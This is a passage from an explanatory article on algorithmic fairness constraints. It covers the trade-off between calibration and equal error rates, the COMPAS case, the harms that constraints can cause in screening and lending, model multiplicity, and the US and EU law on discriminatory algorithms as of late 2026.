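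A regulator who wants a constraint must also decide what to equalise, and calibration and equal errors conflict, as explained earlier. The equation behind the proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* defines a straight line for each group. With *b* now the share of the group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who do not and *y* that of those who do, the line is

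*y* = 1 − *x* × (1 − *b*)/*b*

Suppose 50% of one group reoffends and 40% of another, and each group's average risk score equals its reoffending rate. If people who do not reoffend average 0.3 in both groups, reoffenders must average 0.7 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. With a better model that lowered the 0.3 to 0.1, reoffenders would average 0.9 and 0.85. The two averages become equal only when prediction is perfect. If both groups reoffended at the same rate, the averages would be equal even with an imperfect model.

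The paper also proves that scores cannot even come close to meeting all the conditions unless prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

The dispute over COMPAS is the best-known example. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues confirm that among defendants who scored seven out of ten, 60% of white people and 61% of Black people reoffended. Both claims were correct. Recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants, so no calibrated but imperfect score could have given the two groups equal error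 rates.

A calibrated score can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups 20% would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score of 30% or more. The official ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%, but uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10%, 20% or 40%. The scores are calibrated for both groups and everyone faces the same cut-off, but the only people detained are the Black defendants who score 40%.

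Unequal error rates do not prove discrimination either. Two groups with the same average risk will usually have different error rates if risk is more spread out in one of them. Narayanan (2025) concludes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness measures are useful as warnings that something may be wrong, but that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Narayanan adds that the argument over COMPAS drew attention away from whether a state should detain people for crimes it predicts they will commit, a question that equal error rates would not have answered.

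### When constraints harm the people they should help

Chohlas-Wood's team makes a strong case against equal rates with the diabetes example described earlier, in which patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would mean screening white patients whose risk is above about 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk is above about 2.5%. Some white patients would have tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

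Equalising errors has a similar effect. With the single 1.5% cut-off, screening misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%. Since there is no shortage of tests, withholding them from Asian patients does not benefit white patients.

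The objection is weaker when places are scarce. The same researchers simulated a city that offers people free rides to court, so that they do not go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the city gets 730 more people to court if it gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents, and 710 if it gives them half. The researchers polled 144 Americans about this choice, and only 19% preferred the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular choice was an equal split. The constraint means that 20 fewer people get to court, but many people would accept that.

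Loans add a further complication, because a borrower who defaults is worse off. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. With a default risk of *p*, the expected change is

75 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p* = 75 − 225 × *p*

which is positive if the risk is below one third. The hypothetical bank stops lending at 20%. Borrowers with risks between 20% and 33% would therefore gain on average from loans that lose the bank money. A constraint helps group B if it leads the bank to lend to these people, and does harm if it pushes the bank to lend to people with even higher risks.

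The hypothetical bank has no applicants with a risk between 20% and 33%. When the groups are the same size, it meets the constraint by refusing people in group A. But if group B makes up less than a fifth of applicants, it is cheaper for the bank to lend to people in group B with a 40% risk than to refuse people in group A. Those borrowers' scores fall by 15 points on average, which would reduce group B's average gain from 25 points to 21. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* calls this "relative harm" and calls a fall in a group's average score "active harm". It proves that requiring equal selection rates can cause either kind when the disadvantaged group makes up a small enough share of applicants.

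Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay is often safer, but it can also backfire. If the bank already approves a larger share of those people in the disadvantaged group than in the other, the constraint can make it lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where a constraint makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

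*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* suggests the more direct approach of maximising the disadvantaged group's expected improvement while capping the profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to people with risks a little above 20%. This avoids the worst harms, but only if someone can predict how loans affect borrowers.

A fairness constraint can also benefit the lender because of how loans affect borrowers. A loan at the break-even point costs the bank nothing today, and in the example it raises the borrower's score by 30 points on average, so the borrower may come back as a better customer. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that in such conditions a lender can do better by giving fairness some weight than by ignoring it. The result is clearest for a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering any group's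 acceptance rate. If the rule equalises the groups partly by refusing people in the better-off group, the lender benefits only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other.

They found the same effect when they applied assumed score changes to real American credit-score data. But they warn that a lender's gain does not always mean borrowers are better off. A lender that counts only correct predictions can benefit when people's finances get worse, because someone who is clearly unable to repay is easy to classify.

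### Weaker incentives and useless tools

A constraint may also reduce the reward for building a better model. Fang and colleagues cite an economic model by Fu and colleagues (2022) in which requiring equal impact leads firms to invest less in accuracy and can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) similarly concludes that requiring medical AI to be equally accurate for all groups can harm disadvantaged patients, even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the system for them. In the paper's economic model, the doctor cares about patients but also earns money from using the AI, and the requirement distorts the doctor's choice of when to use it.

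These are theoretical results, and the size of the effect depends on the case. If the hypothetical bank could learn exactly who would repay, its average profit per applicant would rise by 92 without a constraint and by 89 if approval rates had to be equal. The constraint would therefore reduce the gain from perfect information by only about 3%, though that could still deter a firm that was barely willing to pay for better data.

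Narayanan objects that fairness constraints demand too little. A hiring tool that picks people at random will, on average, select every group at the same rate, so it can pass a bias audit even though its choices are unrelated to who can do the job. Narayanan knows of no vendor of hiring tools that has let independent researchers test whether its scores predict performance. Journalists testing one video-interview product found that the same recording got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An employer should therefore ask for evidence that a tool works before asking whether it is fair.

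### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can sometimes reduce a gap between groups without using separate cut-offs. Suppose two models each shortlist 100 applicants, and 70 on each list would do the job well. The first list includes 20 people from group B and the second includes 35. The employer can use the second model without getting fewer capable applicants.

Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two forms. In predictive multiplicity, models with the same overall accuracy make different predictions about particular people, as in the shortlist example. In procedural multiplicity, models reach the same predictions in different ways. The paper cites a study of two credit models that made the same decision about every applicant, so an auditor who saw only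 the decisions could not have told which model relied on gender and which on income and tax history.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that unless a model is as accurate as the data allow, other models exist that are about as accurate but make different mistakes. A developer's first model is therefore unlikely to be the least discriminatory. Finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than the first.

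This is a good answer to the claim that narrowing a gap must reduce accuracy, but the narrowing may be small. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many kinds of model for the Kansas programme, and every one had a large racial gap before correction. They concluded that choosing among models would not have been enough, and only group-specific cut-offs brought the gap close to zero. If a developer tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap will also be partly due to luck, so the developer should check the model on new data.

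### What the law requires in late 2026

American law restricts the most efficient form of constraint, which is to set a different cut-off for each group. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot lower the cut-off for group B to equalise selection rates. Lenders cannot use race or sex in this way either, as the audit of the online loan platform noted. Searching for a less discriminatory model carries less legal risk, because everyone faces the same model and cut-off. The law is less settled on how far developers may use race or sex to choose between models.

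No general American rule requires equal selection rates. But *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a claimant can rebut a firm's justification for unequal rates by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. In 2024 several federal and state regulators were telling firms to look for such alternatives themselves.

The federal government has since changed course. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, described earlier, went further. Private claimants can still sue, as Mobley has sued Workday.

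Some states and cities have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, whether a company tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New York City requires employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results, but it doesn't limit how much a tool's outcomes may differ between groups.

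European Union law also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Meding explains that, unlike disparate treatment in America, it requires no proof of intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group, and an organisation can justify it if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

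The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Their providers must examine training data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also guard against biased outputs feeding back into its data. The Act lets providers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. It does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable, and Meding expects technical standards to clarify some of its provisions.

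These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the first of the high-risk rules, which cover recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. European employers and lenders must still obey older discrimination laws, whether a person or a model makes the decision.
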